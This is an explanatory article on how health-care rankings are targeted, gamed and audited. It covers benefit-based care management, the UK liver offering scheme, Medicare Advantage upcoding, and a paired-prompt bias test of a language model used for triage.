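A count of chronic conditions tracks illness more closely than cost does, but it doesn't measure how much a programme can help each patient. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator. A model will correctly predict that this patient will use a lot of hospital care, but a nurse who arranges appointments can change almost none of that use. A patient in advanced cancer treatment may already have a team that coordinates all their care, so a call from a second team could be redundant or confusing. Someone who has just started insulin may be at lower risk than either of these patients but benefit much more from the same call.

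A risk score can be perfectly accurate for all three patients, but it predicts what will happen to them without extra help. The programme needs an estimate of how much its help would change that outcome.

### Four patients, two rankings

Expected benefit is the difference between a patient's expected outcome without the programme and with it. Let Y be a bad outcome, such as a hospital stay in the next six months. Y(0) is the outcome if the patient stays outside the programme, and Y(1) is the outcome if the patient joins. For people whose records look like x,

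risk = E[Y(0) | X = x]

benefit = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x].

The table applies both definitions to four invented patients.

| Patient | Chance of a hospital stay without the programme | Chance with it | Expected benefit | Rank by risk | Rank by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a coma, on a ventilator | 90% | 88% | 2 points | 1 | 4 |
| In cancer treatment, with a coordinator | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 2 | 2 |
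| Newly on insulin | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 3 | 1 |
| Mild asthma | 4% | 1% | 3 points | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the programme has two places. Ranking by risk gives them to the comatose patient and the cancer patient, which prevents 7 hospital stays for every 100 such pairs. Ranking by benefit gives them to the insulin patient and the cancer patient, which prevents 25. A better forecast of risk would not close this gap, because the risks in the table are already exact.

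The programme removes three-quarters of the asthma patient's risk, yet that patient ranks third by benefit because the risk was small. Nobody's benefit can exceed their risk, so risk is useful for ruling people out. If a programme cut everyone's risk by the same fraction, the two rankings would be identical. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a more general condition: a single cut-off on a well-calibrated risk score can be the best rule if the value of acting always rises with risk and does not depend on a person's group. In the table, benefit rises from 3 to 20 and then falls to 5 and 2 as risk increases. The condition therefore fails among the highest-risk patients, and a programme with few places chooses nearly all its patients from that group.

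### The Medicaid comparison

Sheth and colleagues compared the two targets in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They followed 9,266 patients of Providence health system clinics in Washington State. The company Waymark ran care management for these clinics, with community health workers, pharmacists, therapists and care coordinators.

From May to August 2024, all the clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, and the teams focused on the top 30 percent. In September, clinics with 4,694 of these high-risk patients started ranking them by predicted benefit instead. The other clinics, with 4,572, kept ranking by risk until the study ended in December. Staff received a new list each month and did not know which rule had produced it.

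Waymark predicted benefit with a causal forest. This method repeatedly splits past patients into groups so that the programme's apparent effect differs as much as possible between groups. It then estimates a new patient's benefit by comparing similar past patients who did and did not take part. The inputs included diagnoses, medicines, how regularly patients took them, earlier visits and the risk score.

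The two rules chose largely different people. Among high-risk patients with both scores, the top third by risk and the top third by benefit overlapped by 20.4 percent. Two unrelated rankings would share about a third of the names on each list, or a fifth of all the names on either list, so the overlap was no greater than chance would produce. Two doctors who reviewed the lists found that the risk rule favoured people with several chronic conditions and many earlier hospital visits. The benefit rule favoured people with newer diagnoses and fewer illnesses, but more refused prescriptions, missed medicines and recent social problems such as losing a reliable supply of food.

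Before the switch, the two groups of clinics had almost the same rate of emergency visits and hospital stays, at 187.8 and 188.2 per 1,000 member-months (a member-month is one person enrolled for one month). Sheth and colleagues compared how the rates changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. They estimated that ranking by benefit reduced visits and stays by 92.4 per 1,000 member-months (95 percent confidence interval 72 to 113), from an expected 187.5. They also estimated that spending fell by $123 per member per month, from an expected $226.

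Changing the order of outreach therefore appears to have halved acute care, a surprisingly large effect. Randomised trials of care management itself have had mixed results, and a well-known trial of the Camden Coalition's programme found no reduction in hospital use. The Medicaid figures are also hard to reconcile. Only 2,845 patients, or 31 percent, completed at least one meeting with the care team, and for them the estimated reduction was 208.4 visits. If the programme helped only these patients, the average reduction over all patients should be about 0.31 × 208.4 = 64 visits, well short of 92.4. Statistical uncertainty could explain part of the difference. The rest would have to come from patients the team never engaged, or from something else that changed at those clinics.

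Providence and Waymark chose which clinics would switch based on the clinics' readiness and whether they had enough outreach history to support the model. Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between clinics, but if the readier clinics also hired staff or extended their hours that autumn, the estimated effect of the new ranking would include the effect of those changes. Sheth and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain the effect if it had a 1.5-fold association with both the choice of clinic and the outcome. Among patients outside the top 30 percent, they found no significant difference between the groups. This makes a cause that affected all of a clinic's patients less likely, but not one that mainly affected heavy users of care.

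Four of the five authors work for Waymark and hold stock options in it, and the company covers its costs from a share of the savings when hospital use falls. The study is good evidence that ranking by risk and ranking by benefit select different people, but its estimate of how much the choice matters needs confirmation in a randomised trial. The study also compared the rankings only among the top 30 percent of patients by risk, so it cannot show how a benefit ranking would perform across all patients.

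### Testing a benefit ranking

An auditor can check a risk score by waiting to see what happens to each patient. Benefit is harder to check because each patient either joins the programme or doesn't, so the auditor can't observe both outcomes and has to compare groups.

Sheth and colleagues did this with a sample kept out of the training data, dividing patients into tenths by predicted benefit and comparing predicted with observed reductions. The slope was 1.08, where 1 means perfect agreement. However, the data came from ordinary practice, in which patients partly select themselves by answering the phone. If people who answer are also more likely to take their medicines, the predicted benefit of the programme may include the effect of that difference, and a check on the same kind of data may repeat the error.

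Random assignment avoids this problem:

1. Score everyone in advance, with a model trained on other patients.
2. Draw lots within each band of scores, so that some people with high scores and some with low scores get an offer of help and others do not.
3. Among the top-ranked, subtract the rate of bad outcomes in the group with an offer from the rate in the group without one.
4. Make the same calculation for the whole sample and compare the two effects.

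A ranking that does no better than chance gives the same effect in steps 3 and 4. The next table shows an invented trial with 10,000 patients, half of whom get an offer. The last column gives the 95 percent margin of error.

| Group | Hospital stays per 100, no offer | Hospital stays per 100, offer | Effect | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 17 | 3 | ±1.5 |
| Top fifth by predicted risk | 50 | 46 | 4 | ±4.4 |
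| Top fifth by predicted benefit | 25 | 15 | 10 | ±3.5 |

The risk score is good at finding people who will go into hospital, since half of its top fifth do so without the programme. But the programme helps these people only about as much as it helps the average patient. In the top fifth by predicted benefit, it prevents more than three times the average number of stays. A trial of 500 patients could not detect this difference, because its top fifth would contain only 100 people and the margin of error on the effect of 10 would be about ±16. Small programmes would therefore have to pool their data.

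Because of noise, the measured effect in the top group will probably be smaller than the model predicts, even if the ranking is useful. The gap can be large because an estimate of benefit is a difference between two uncertain quantities.

If a programme has fewer places than eligible patients, some will miss out under any rule, and a lottery at least lets staff learn from the outcome. Staff may still object that a lottery denies help to people who need it. Where a lottery is unacceptable, an auditor can look for something in normal practice that works almost like one. For instance, a programme may admit everyone above the 97th percentile of a score. Patients just above and below this line are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes at the line is probably an effect of the programme. This estimate applies only to people near the line, who may respond differently from those at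 the top. An organisation that introduces a new ranking gradually can also draw lots to decide which clinics start first. Waymark and Providence could have done this if they had enough clinics.

The auditor must also ask what the ranking counts as a benefit. Waymark's target was a reduction in acute care visits. Visits, like cost, measure the care patients use, so this target can overlook patients who cannot get to a hospital.

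Finally, a ranking can only work if staff follow it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in employment services that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. An auditor who compared only the jobseekers' outcomes might have concluded that the estimates were poor, so a trial needs a record of whom staff contacted and what they offered.

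### The UK liver score

The United Kingdom has used a benefit ranking to allocate livers since March 2018. Previously, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient by estimated need. Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, it now ranks patients across the country by a Transplant Benefit Score and uses that ranking to offer most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to centres, which choose the patient.

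Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the service built the score. One statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list and another predicts survival after a transplant. The developers used a separate set of patients to simulate who would have received livers under each model alone and under the two combined. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in these simulations, the benefit rule reduced deaths on the list and maximised years of life across all patients. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*.

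The calculation covers only five years:

score = expected years alive in the next five with this liver − expected years alive in the next five without it.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, attributes the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began and argues that the limit understates the benefit for younger people. Suppose a man of 30 would live 3 more years without a transplant and 33 with one, while a woman of 65 would live 1 year without and 12 with. He gains 30 years and she gains 11. Within the five-year window, he gains 5 − 3 = 2 years and she gains 5 − 1 = 4, so she ranks first. She would still rank first with a ten-year window, where the gains would be 7 and 9 years. He ranks first only if the window is longer than 14 years.

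A short window can also turn a benefit ranking into a risk ranking. If nearly everyone who gets a liver survives the five years, the first term of the score is close to 5 for every patient, so differences in the score come almost entirely from how soon patients would die without a transplant.

The patient groups also question the weight the score gives to age. They quote a modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which found that the algorithm predicts more benefit as patients get older. It even predicted more benefit for older patients whose disease was too mild to meet the minimum criteria for the waiting list than for many younger patients with severe disease. This is a more serious criticism than long waits alone, because it suggests that the score may estimate benefit wrongly even by its own definition. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic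 bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reported in 2023 that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The patient groups accept that the scheme was never meant to equalise waits.

According to the same report, the transplant service replied that it has to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. Its own monitoring report, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, gives this defence some support. The share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6 to 12 percent after the change, compared with 10 to 11 percent before it. Some years were therefore clearly better than under the old system, but not all. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The median age of adults joining the list stayed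 about the same, but the age mix of people who received livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly.

The service also updated the score's statistical estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it gave zero weight to whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. It then held a full review. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report in September 2025, the review committee recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life. In the draft, the committee also recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, and called for an appeals process and a tool people could use to calculate a patient's priority. PSC Support, which represents people with a disease that scars the bile ducts, welcomed these proposals but complained that some changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

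Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its work and that implementation would follow. In July 2026, the service's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

### Passing over the worst off

A benefit ranking can put the sickest patient last, as it did with the comatose patient. Many people think medicine should help such patients first, and most countries allocate livers mainly by urgency. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of medical staff, patients and students, describes urgency and capacity to benefit as competing principles. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* notes that there is still no consensus on whether allocation should consider benefit at all, and that some people are uneasy about basing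 treatment on predicted outcomes.

Ranking by urgency also has a drawback, because the sickest patients often do worse after a transplant. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that a sickest-first rule with no upper limit on severity can lead to futile operations. A liver used in such an operation might have given another patient many more years of life.

The objection is harder to answer when the programme causes the low predicted benefit. If nurses contact patients only by phone, people without a stable number will gain little, and a model trained on past results will rank them low. The organisation may then never learn how to help them. Waymark's teams also met patients in places such as food banks and homeless shelters, which may be one reason its benefit rule did not steer the teams away from people with social problems. An auditor who finds a disadvantaged group near the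 bottom of a benefit ranking should ask whether a different service would help its members more.

Beyond that, whether to prioritise the worst off or those who would gain most is a value judgement. An organisation can state its choice in the target, for instance by multiplying each person's expected benefit by a weight that rises with the severity of their condition. In the four-patient example, the comatose patient would rank above the insulin patient only if the same reduction in risk counted more than ten times as much for the comatose patient. People can debate the weights, and an auditor can check whether the ranking follows them.

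The organisation also has to say what it means by worst off. One patient quoted in the joint statement waited more than three years for a liver and was too ill to work by the second year. A score based only on survival gives no weight to quality of life during the wait. The organisation would still have to choose between aims if it considered only survival. The UK scheme aims both to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a liver could give ten extra years to a patient who can safely wait for another, or three to a patient who will otherwise die this month. Maximising years of life alone would favour the patient who can wait, while reducing deaths on the list alone would favour the patient who would die this month.

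## Gaming by insurers and providers whose payments depend on a score

Medicare Advantage insurers submit the diagnoses used in their members' risk scores, so they can raise their payments by upcoding. This gives them more control over scores than patients waiting for a liver, who can do little to change theirs. Doctors and hospitals have the same incentive to upcode if the insurer shares the money with them.

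### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a contest between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first announces a rule for classifying people. Contestant sees the rule and, before Jury applies it, can change their own data, weighing the benefit of a better result against the cost of the change. Jury wants a rule that classifies people as their original data warrants, even when it is applied to the changed data.

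For instance, an insurer might pay clinics a $1,000 bonus for a quality score of at least 80. Each point that a clinic adds by exaggerating might cost it $100 in staff time and legal risk. A clinic that deserves a 73 will spend $700 to reach 80, but one that deserves a 69 would have to spend $1,100, so it will not try. If clinics that would break even also exaggerate, every clinic that deserves at least 70 gets the bonus. The insurer can correct for this by raising the cut-off to 90, so that only clinics that deserve at least 80 get the bonus. However, those that deserve between 80 and 89 then have to exaggerate to get it.

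This correction works only if every clinic has the same costs. A clinic that deserves an 85 and does not exaggerate misses the new cut-off. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) notes that Hardt and colleagues' positive results do not hold when groups have different costs. Jury may also not know the costs. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), it therefore has to improve its rule over repeated rounds by watching how people respond.

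Keeping a scoring rule secret offers limited protection against gaming. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies a case in which the party being scored does not know the rule and estimates it from examples, as website owners do with search engines. An insurer with millions of claims would have plenty of examples. In Medicare, insurers do not need to estimate the rule, because the government publishes the risk-adjustment formula.

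Data can also change in response to a score without anyone lying. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, distinguish misreporting, in which only the reported value changes, from genuine modification, in which the true value changes too. An insurer that stops a member's kidney disease from getting worse has changed the true value. In Medicare, a private plan may also record a real condition that traditional Medicare would have missed. An auditor who only counts recorded diagnoses cannot tell which of these has happened.

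### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Medicare multiplies a base rate by the member's risk score, which compares the member's expected costs with those of the average person in traditional Medicare. The formula for the score adds amounts for age, sex, other personal details and certain diagnoses, which it sorts into groups called hierarchical condition categories. If a member has diagnoses at several stages of the same disease, only the most serious stage counts. Diagnoses from one year determine the payment for the next.

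MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. His plan received $6,726 a year based on his personal details and $1,284 for diabetes without complications, for a total of $8,010. If the plan also recorded vascular disease, it received another $3,620, for a total of $11,630. The 20 most common diagnosis categories each add about $3,400 a year on average.

A diagnosis counts only if it comes from a hospital or from an appointment held in person or by video, and if evidence in the medical record supports it. To find more diagnoses, plans search old claims and prescriptions for signs of unrecorded conditions. For example, someone who takes insulin probably has diabetes. Plans also visit members at home for health risk assessments, and pay nurses and medical assistants to check patients' charts for diagnoses missing from the bills. Some plans and vendors use AI to identify the charts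 most likely to bring in revenue, so the chart review has its own ranking system, which targets revenue. Some plans also pay doctors for each diagnosis code they submit, which makes the number of codes an operating target for the doctors.

MedPAC estimates that health risk assessments and chart reviews accounted for about $34 billion in payments in 2023, or 8 percent of the total. It counted only conditions that appeared in no other record of a doctor's or hospital visit during the year.

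### Official estimates of the coding gap

Economists have studied the effect for more than a decade. Geruso and Layton's 2020 paper on upcoding used county-level data that predate the current payment formula. According to MedPAC's summary, people's risk scores grew about 6 percent faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after they joined a private plan, and about 2 percent faster in the second.

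MedPAC estimates the effect of coding on risk scores by comparing people in private plans with people in traditional Medicare of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status. It assumes that these groups are equally ill on average and attributes any gap in their scores to coding. By this measure, private plans' scores were 17 percent higher than traditional Medicare's in 2023 and 14 percent higher in 2024. MedPAC projects a gap of 10 percent for 2026.

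Most of the fall comes from V28, a new version of the formula that CMS introduced in stages from 2024 and has applied in full since the start of 2026. V28 removes some diagnoses, such as angina, that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare, and limits the value of others. For example, private plans had recorded diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare, and uncomplicated diabetes less often. All three diabetes categories now have the same value, so a plan gains nothing by adding complications. MedPAC calculates that the 2024 gap would have been about 18 percent under the old version alone and 9 percent under V28 alone.

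The law also requires CMS to reduce all private plans' scores by at least 5.9 percent, and CMS has applied the minimum every year since 2014. Scores that were 10 percent higher are still about 4 percent higher after the reduction (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035), and MedPAC expects this gap to cost Medicare $22 billion in 2026. The reduction's weakness, like that of the higher cut-off for clinics, is that it treats honest and aggressive plans alike. About half of the insurers, covering 16 percent of members, recorded too few extra diagnoses in 2024 to offset the reduction, while eight had scores more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare's.

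V28 is better targeted. It narrowed the gap by 11.5 percentage points for insurers with gaps of 20 to 25 percent under the old version, and by 5.5 points for those with gaps of 10 to 15 percent. The effect still varies a lot. Three insurers that started near 15 percent ended at 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts to Curb Costs* reports that several MedPAC commissioners called V28 a blunt tool that also penalises smaller or more compliant insurers.

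The industry disputes the size of the gap. AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), an article from the insurers' trade association, argues that CMS rejected MedPAC's figures when it kept the reduction at 5.9 percent. This is weak evidence, since CMS has chosen the minimum year after year regardless of the estimates. Buck's *Before You Read MedPAC's March Report* (2026), a memo from an industry group, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that questions MedPAC's method and conclusions. MedPAC's projections do change. In March 2025 it put that year's gap at 16 percent, and a year later at 12 percent, mainly because new data showed a larger effect from V28 and slower growth in coding. However, several recent studies using other methods, including one that followed people who switched from traditional Medicare to private plans, found slightly larger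 gaps than MedPAC did for the years before V28.

In January 2026, CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews unless the plan has linked them to a particular visit. In the letter *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, researchers at the think tank Brookings calculate from CMS's projections that the proposed policies would narrow the gap by 2.4 percentage points in 2027, which would not be enough to close it based on MedPAC's figures. They also warn that insurers may recapture many of the lost diagnoses, for example by reporting them in another way.

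CMS can also check whether a sample of medical records supports the diagnoses. MedPAC describes these audits as limited so far, but the available results show serious problems with the supporting evidence. The health department's inspector general has done similar audits of high-risk diagnoses under 30 or more contracts. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that insurers searched charts for diagnoses to add without checking those they had already submitted.

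### Why equal diagnosis rates can hide unequal gaming

An auditor might start with the plans that record the most diagnoses, but a simple model shows why this can go wrong. Let e be the number of percentage points by which a plan exaggerates the share of its members who have a condition. The plan gains b dollars for each point. The exaggeration costs it λe²/2 dollars, where λ (lambda) reflects how strongly the risk of audits, fines or scandal deters it. The plan's net gain is

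be − λe²/2.

A little more exaggeration brings in b per point and costs λe per point. The plan therefore stops where the two are equal, at

e = b/λ.

In a plan with 1,000 members, one percentage point is ten people. If each diagnosis is worth $3,600, b is $36,000. The table compares two such plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| True share with the condition | 14% | 10% |
| λ | $18,000 | $6,000 |
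| Exaggeration, b/λ | 2 points | 6 points |
| Recorded share | 16% | 16% |
| Net gain | $36,000 | $108,000 |

Both plans record the condition in 16 percent of their members, but plan B exaggerates three times as much. An auditor who sees only the recorded share cannot tell the two plans apart, or tell either from an honest plan in which 16 percent of members really have the condition.

The model also helps to compare policies. When V28 removes a diagnosis from the formula, b falls to zero and the plan has no reason to exaggerate that diagnosis. Audits with penalties raise λ. The across-the-board reduction recovers some money for Medicare, but it lowers b by only 5.9 percent, so plan B's exaggeration falls only from 6 points to about 5.6.

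Competition can make b larger than the payment. MedPAC describes three hypothetical plans whose members are identical and cost $900 a month. A plan with a risk score of 0.97 can offer $15 a month in extra benefits, while one that has raised its score to 1.03 through coding can offer $52. A plan with the top quality rating and an accurate score of 0.97 gets a bonus but can offer only $49. MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said the system "creates irresistible incentives to play the game", according to HMP Global Learning Network.

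### Ranking plans by their willingness to game

*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version of this model and calls λ the gaming deterrence parameter. It assumes that all plans face the same payment formula and the same cost curve, and differ only in λ and in how ill their members are. It proves that a plan's recorded rate sets a lower limit on λ but no upper limit. In the example, neither plan can have exaggerated by more than the 16 points it recorded, so λ is at least 36,000/16 = $2,250 for both. The closer the true rate is to 16 percent, the higher λ must be, and the recorded rate is consistent with a plan that never exaggerates.

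Ranking plans by this lower limit can put the wrong one under suspicion. In an example from Chang and colleagues, one plan has a λ of 10 and a true rate of 5 percent, and another has a λ of 30 and a true rate of 12 percent. The plans record rates of 10 and about 14 percent, which give lower limits of 5 and 3.66. The second plan looks more willing to game because its recorded rate is higher, but it exaggerates less and has sicker members.

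An auditor can still rank the plans by estimating what each would have recorded for the same people. If both plans in the table had members with a true rate of 10 percent, plan A would record 12 percent and plan B 16 percent. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the plan with the higher rate for the same people always has the lower λ. Their procedure treats membership of a plan like a medical treatment and the diagnosis as its outcome:

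1. Train a model to predict whether people receive the diagnosis from their characteristics and their plan.
2. For each pair of plans, predict how often the same people would receive the diagnosis in one plan and in the other.
3. Sort the plans by these comparisons.

The auditor needs data on everything that affects both people's choice of plan and their health, and every kind of person must have some chance of being in each plan. The method also assumes that gaming is the only reason plans would record different rates for the same people, so a plan with better doctors or fuller records would appear to be gaming. In Medicare Advantage, the auditor would have to find comparable members partly from earlier diagnoses, which may come from the plans being audited.

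Chang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data for 20 organisations with 500 people each, choosing each organisation's λ themselves. When members' health differed strongly between organisations, seven audits guided by their best method caught an average of 86 percent of the five worst offenders, compared with 52 percent for a standard outlier detector. When the differences were largest, auditing the organisations with the most diagnoses was worse than choosing at random. When members' health did not differ, the new method had no advantage over the outlier detector. The simulated data satisfied the assumptions needed to compare organisations, but real data may not.

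Their test on Medicare data is much weaker evidence. They used data on 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, because private insurers' claims are hard to obtain, and treated each US state as a single organisation. They ranked the states by how readily providers there diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with measures of for-profit care, which other researchers suspect of encouraging upcoding. Only one of the five was statistically significant, with a correlation of 0.29, and testing 104 unrelated statistics would produce about five significant results by chance. The test therefore doesn't show that the method would find the insurers that upcode most.

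### Estimating how many diagnoses are false

People with severe malnutrition die more often than similar people without it, but writing "malnutrition" in a healthy person's record does not make that person more likely to die. Zapzalka and colleagues use such differences between real and false diagnoses to estimate the misreporting rate, the share of recorded diagnoses that are false. They compare private plans with traditional Medicare, where they assume nobody has an incentive to misreport.

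Suppose that in traditional Medicare a condition raises the risk of death within a year by 20 percentage points. In a private plan, people with the diagnosis die only 15 points more often than similar people without it. If the condition is equally dangerous for everyone, a quarter of the plan's diagnoses must be false, because three-quarters with an effect of 20 and a quarter with no effect average 15. The general formula is

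misreporting rate = (T − N) / D.

N is the difference in deaths between similar members of the private plan with and without the recorded diagnosis. T is the condition's true effect among the kinds of people who have the diagnosis in the plan, and D is its true effect among the kinds who do not. The researchers estimate T and D from traditional Medicare. In the example, T and D are both 20 and N is 15.

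The formula depends on four assumptions. The plan must record every true case, so that nobody in its comparison group has the condition, and its false diagnoses must fall at random among people without it. The researchers must observe everything that affects both the diagnosis and the risk of death. The condition must also have the same effect on similar people in private plans and in traditional Medicare.

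Zapzalka and colleagues first simulated loan applicants who lied about having a job, using personal details from 30,000 real credit-card customers. Their method recovered the true misreporting rate even when some applicants had really found work. They then studied people who had moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan, so they could match people on diagnoses from the year before the move, which no private plan had influenced.

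The estimated misreporting rates were close to zero for two diagnoses that do not affect payment, as one would expect if insurers falsify only diagnoses that increase their payments. The rates were clearly above zero for two diagnoses that do affect payment, one of which was protein-calorie malnutrition, which CMS later dropped from the formula. For the other, the researchers examined five insurers separately and found rates significantly above zero in two.

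The unpaid diagnoses are a useful check, but the test covers only four conditions. The estimates become unstable when a condition has little effect on the outcome, so the researchers considered only conditions that raised the risk of death by more than 10 percentage points. That threshold probably excludes many common conditions, such as obesity, for which private plans record far more cases than traditional Medicare.

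### The argument that private plans keep fuller records

Zapzalka and colleagues report that insurers attribute their higher diagnosis rates to better care. Screening and home visits can find illnesses that traditional Medicare would have missed. Part of this is surely right. Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly for procedures, so they have little reason to record every diagnosis. MedPAC lists fuller documentation among the causes of the gap, so its estimate of the gap is not an estimate of fraud.

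But Medicare can overpay for true diagnoses as well, because it calculates the payment for each condition from traditional Medicare's records, which are incomplete. Suppose 20 of every 100 people have a condition that adds $6,000 to the cost of their care, an average of $1,200 per person. Traditional Medicare records ten of the cases. The other ten raise the average cost of the 90 people without a recorded diagnosis by $667. The formula therefore adds $667 for everyone and a further $5,333 for each recorded case. This gives the right average for traditional Medicare: $667 + 0.10 × $5,333 = $1,200. A private plan that has equally ill members and records all 20 cases receives $667 + 0.20 × $5,333 = $1,733 per member. Medicare overpays the plan by $533 per member, even though all the diagnoses are true.

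Fuller records can also distort the misreporting estimate. A plan that looks harder for a condition will probably find milder cases. Suppose three-quarters of its cases raise the risk of death by 20 percentage points, and the rest, though real, raise it by only 4. The average effect is then 16 points, and the formula gives a misreporting rate of 20 percent even though the plan has misreported nothing.

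The most direct way to separate the explanations is to measure people's health independently. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues that did this with laboratory data and medical records. Obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, although diabetes was. In payment data, however, other researchers found that private plans reported obesity 96 percent more often and stage 3 kidney disease 56 percent more often. Sicker members are therefore unlikely to explain the higher reported rates of these conditions. Private plans may instead have recorded many real cases that traditional Medicare missed. To find out, an auditor would compare each person's diagnoses with their test results in both programmes. If private plans' diagnoses match the tests and traditional Medicare's miss cases, the insurers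 are right that their records are fuller. The plans are upcoding if the tests don't support many of their diagnoses.

When test results are missing, evidence about treatment can help show whether a rise in risk scores reflects more illness. MedPAC describes a working paper which found that after doctors joined corporate-owned practices, their Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five. But the patients did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. If the doctors had been discovering that much untreated illness, they would normally have prescribed something for it.

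Changes in payment provide another test. A plan that records angina to support good care has no reason to stop once V28 no longer pays for it, so a sharp drop would suggest that the plan had been recording it for the payment. In June, MedPAC (2026) presented a preliminary analysis of how the diagnoses that V28 includes or excludes affect overall coding rates. A drop would not prove that the earlier diagnoses were false, since a plan might also cut back on home visits that had found real illness. An auditor would still have to read a random sample of charts from both programmes and count both missing and unsupported diagnoses.

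## Testing a ranking from outside

Most people who suspect that a ranking disadvantages them have no medical charts or payment data to check it with. They can only use the system and see what it returns. An outside audit does this systematically, without access to the owner's code, data or documents. It can show which features affect the ranking, by how much and for whom, but it gives much weaker evidence of what the owner meant the software to optimise.

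*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to field experiments in the 1970s, in which government economists tested landlords for racial discrimination. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. The paper proposes similar tests of internet platforms. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, whereas an audit of an algorithm usually targets one company, which may resist.

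The auditor first has to decide what would count as a failure. *Auditing as policy* (O'Neill, 2023), a note for the OECD's competition committee, suggests listing who could be harmed and how, then choosing a measurement for each harm. O'Neill's example is hiring software that scores applicants from 1 to 100 and sorts them into three tiers, from which managers choose people to interview. An auditor could compare women's and men's average scores, their shares of each tier or their interview rates. These measurements can give different results. If the top tier starts at 80, an applicant who scores 85 instead of 95 lowers their group's average but stays in the same tier.

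### Paired-profile tests

A paired-profile test submits two queries or cases that differ in one feature and compares the results. To find out whether a plan site treats poorer shoppers differently, an auditor could enter the same age, zip code and drugs twice and change only the income:

1. Draw a sample of base cases that resembles the people who use the site.
2. Copy each case and change one feature.
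3. Submit both versions at the same time, from the same location and with no search history.
4. Submit some cases twice without any change, to measure how much the order varies by itself.
5. Compare the differences within the changed pairs with those within the unchanged pairs.

The unit of analysis is the base case. Suppose an auditor writes 40 cases and runs each pair ten times, for 400 comparisons. If 80 percent of the variation in the results is between cases and 20 percent between runs, the 400 comparisons give only as much information as 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 49, independent ones. Repeated runs help to measure noise, but beyond that the auditor learns more from new cases. For the same reason, a list of 39 plans counts as one ranking, not 39 separate observations.

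In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) used paired sentences to test a language model on emergency triage. Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Zhang took 220 patient records from a public hospital dataset and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, to assign each patient a level. The prompt gave the patient's sex, race, age, main complaint and vital signs.

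The test covered 32 circumstances that should not affect the level, such as insurance, employment and neighbourhood crime. Zhang calls them proxy variables because they can stand in for traits such as poverty or race. They are inputs to the model, unlike the proxies in earlier sections, which are targets. ChatGPT drafted a favourable and an unfavourable sentence for each circumstance, and Zhang edited them. The model then rated every patient with no added sentence, with the favourable one and with the unfavourable one.

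For three-quarters of the 32 circumstances, the two sentences led to significantly different average levels. Chance would produce one or two such results, so the model was clearly sensitive to the added text. Some circumstances also moved the level in the same direction whichever sentence Zhang used. Zhang concludes that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. But the added sentence always opened the description, and any opening sentence might have had some effect. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the colour of the patient's coat, would have tested this.

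Many of the pairs also differ in more than one feature. The uninsured patient "reports delaying care due to cost", and a delay can matter medically. The employment pair contrasts steady office work with night shifts, manual labour and frequent fatigue. If the two patients in a pair receive different levels, an auditor cannot tell which difference caused the change or which level is right.

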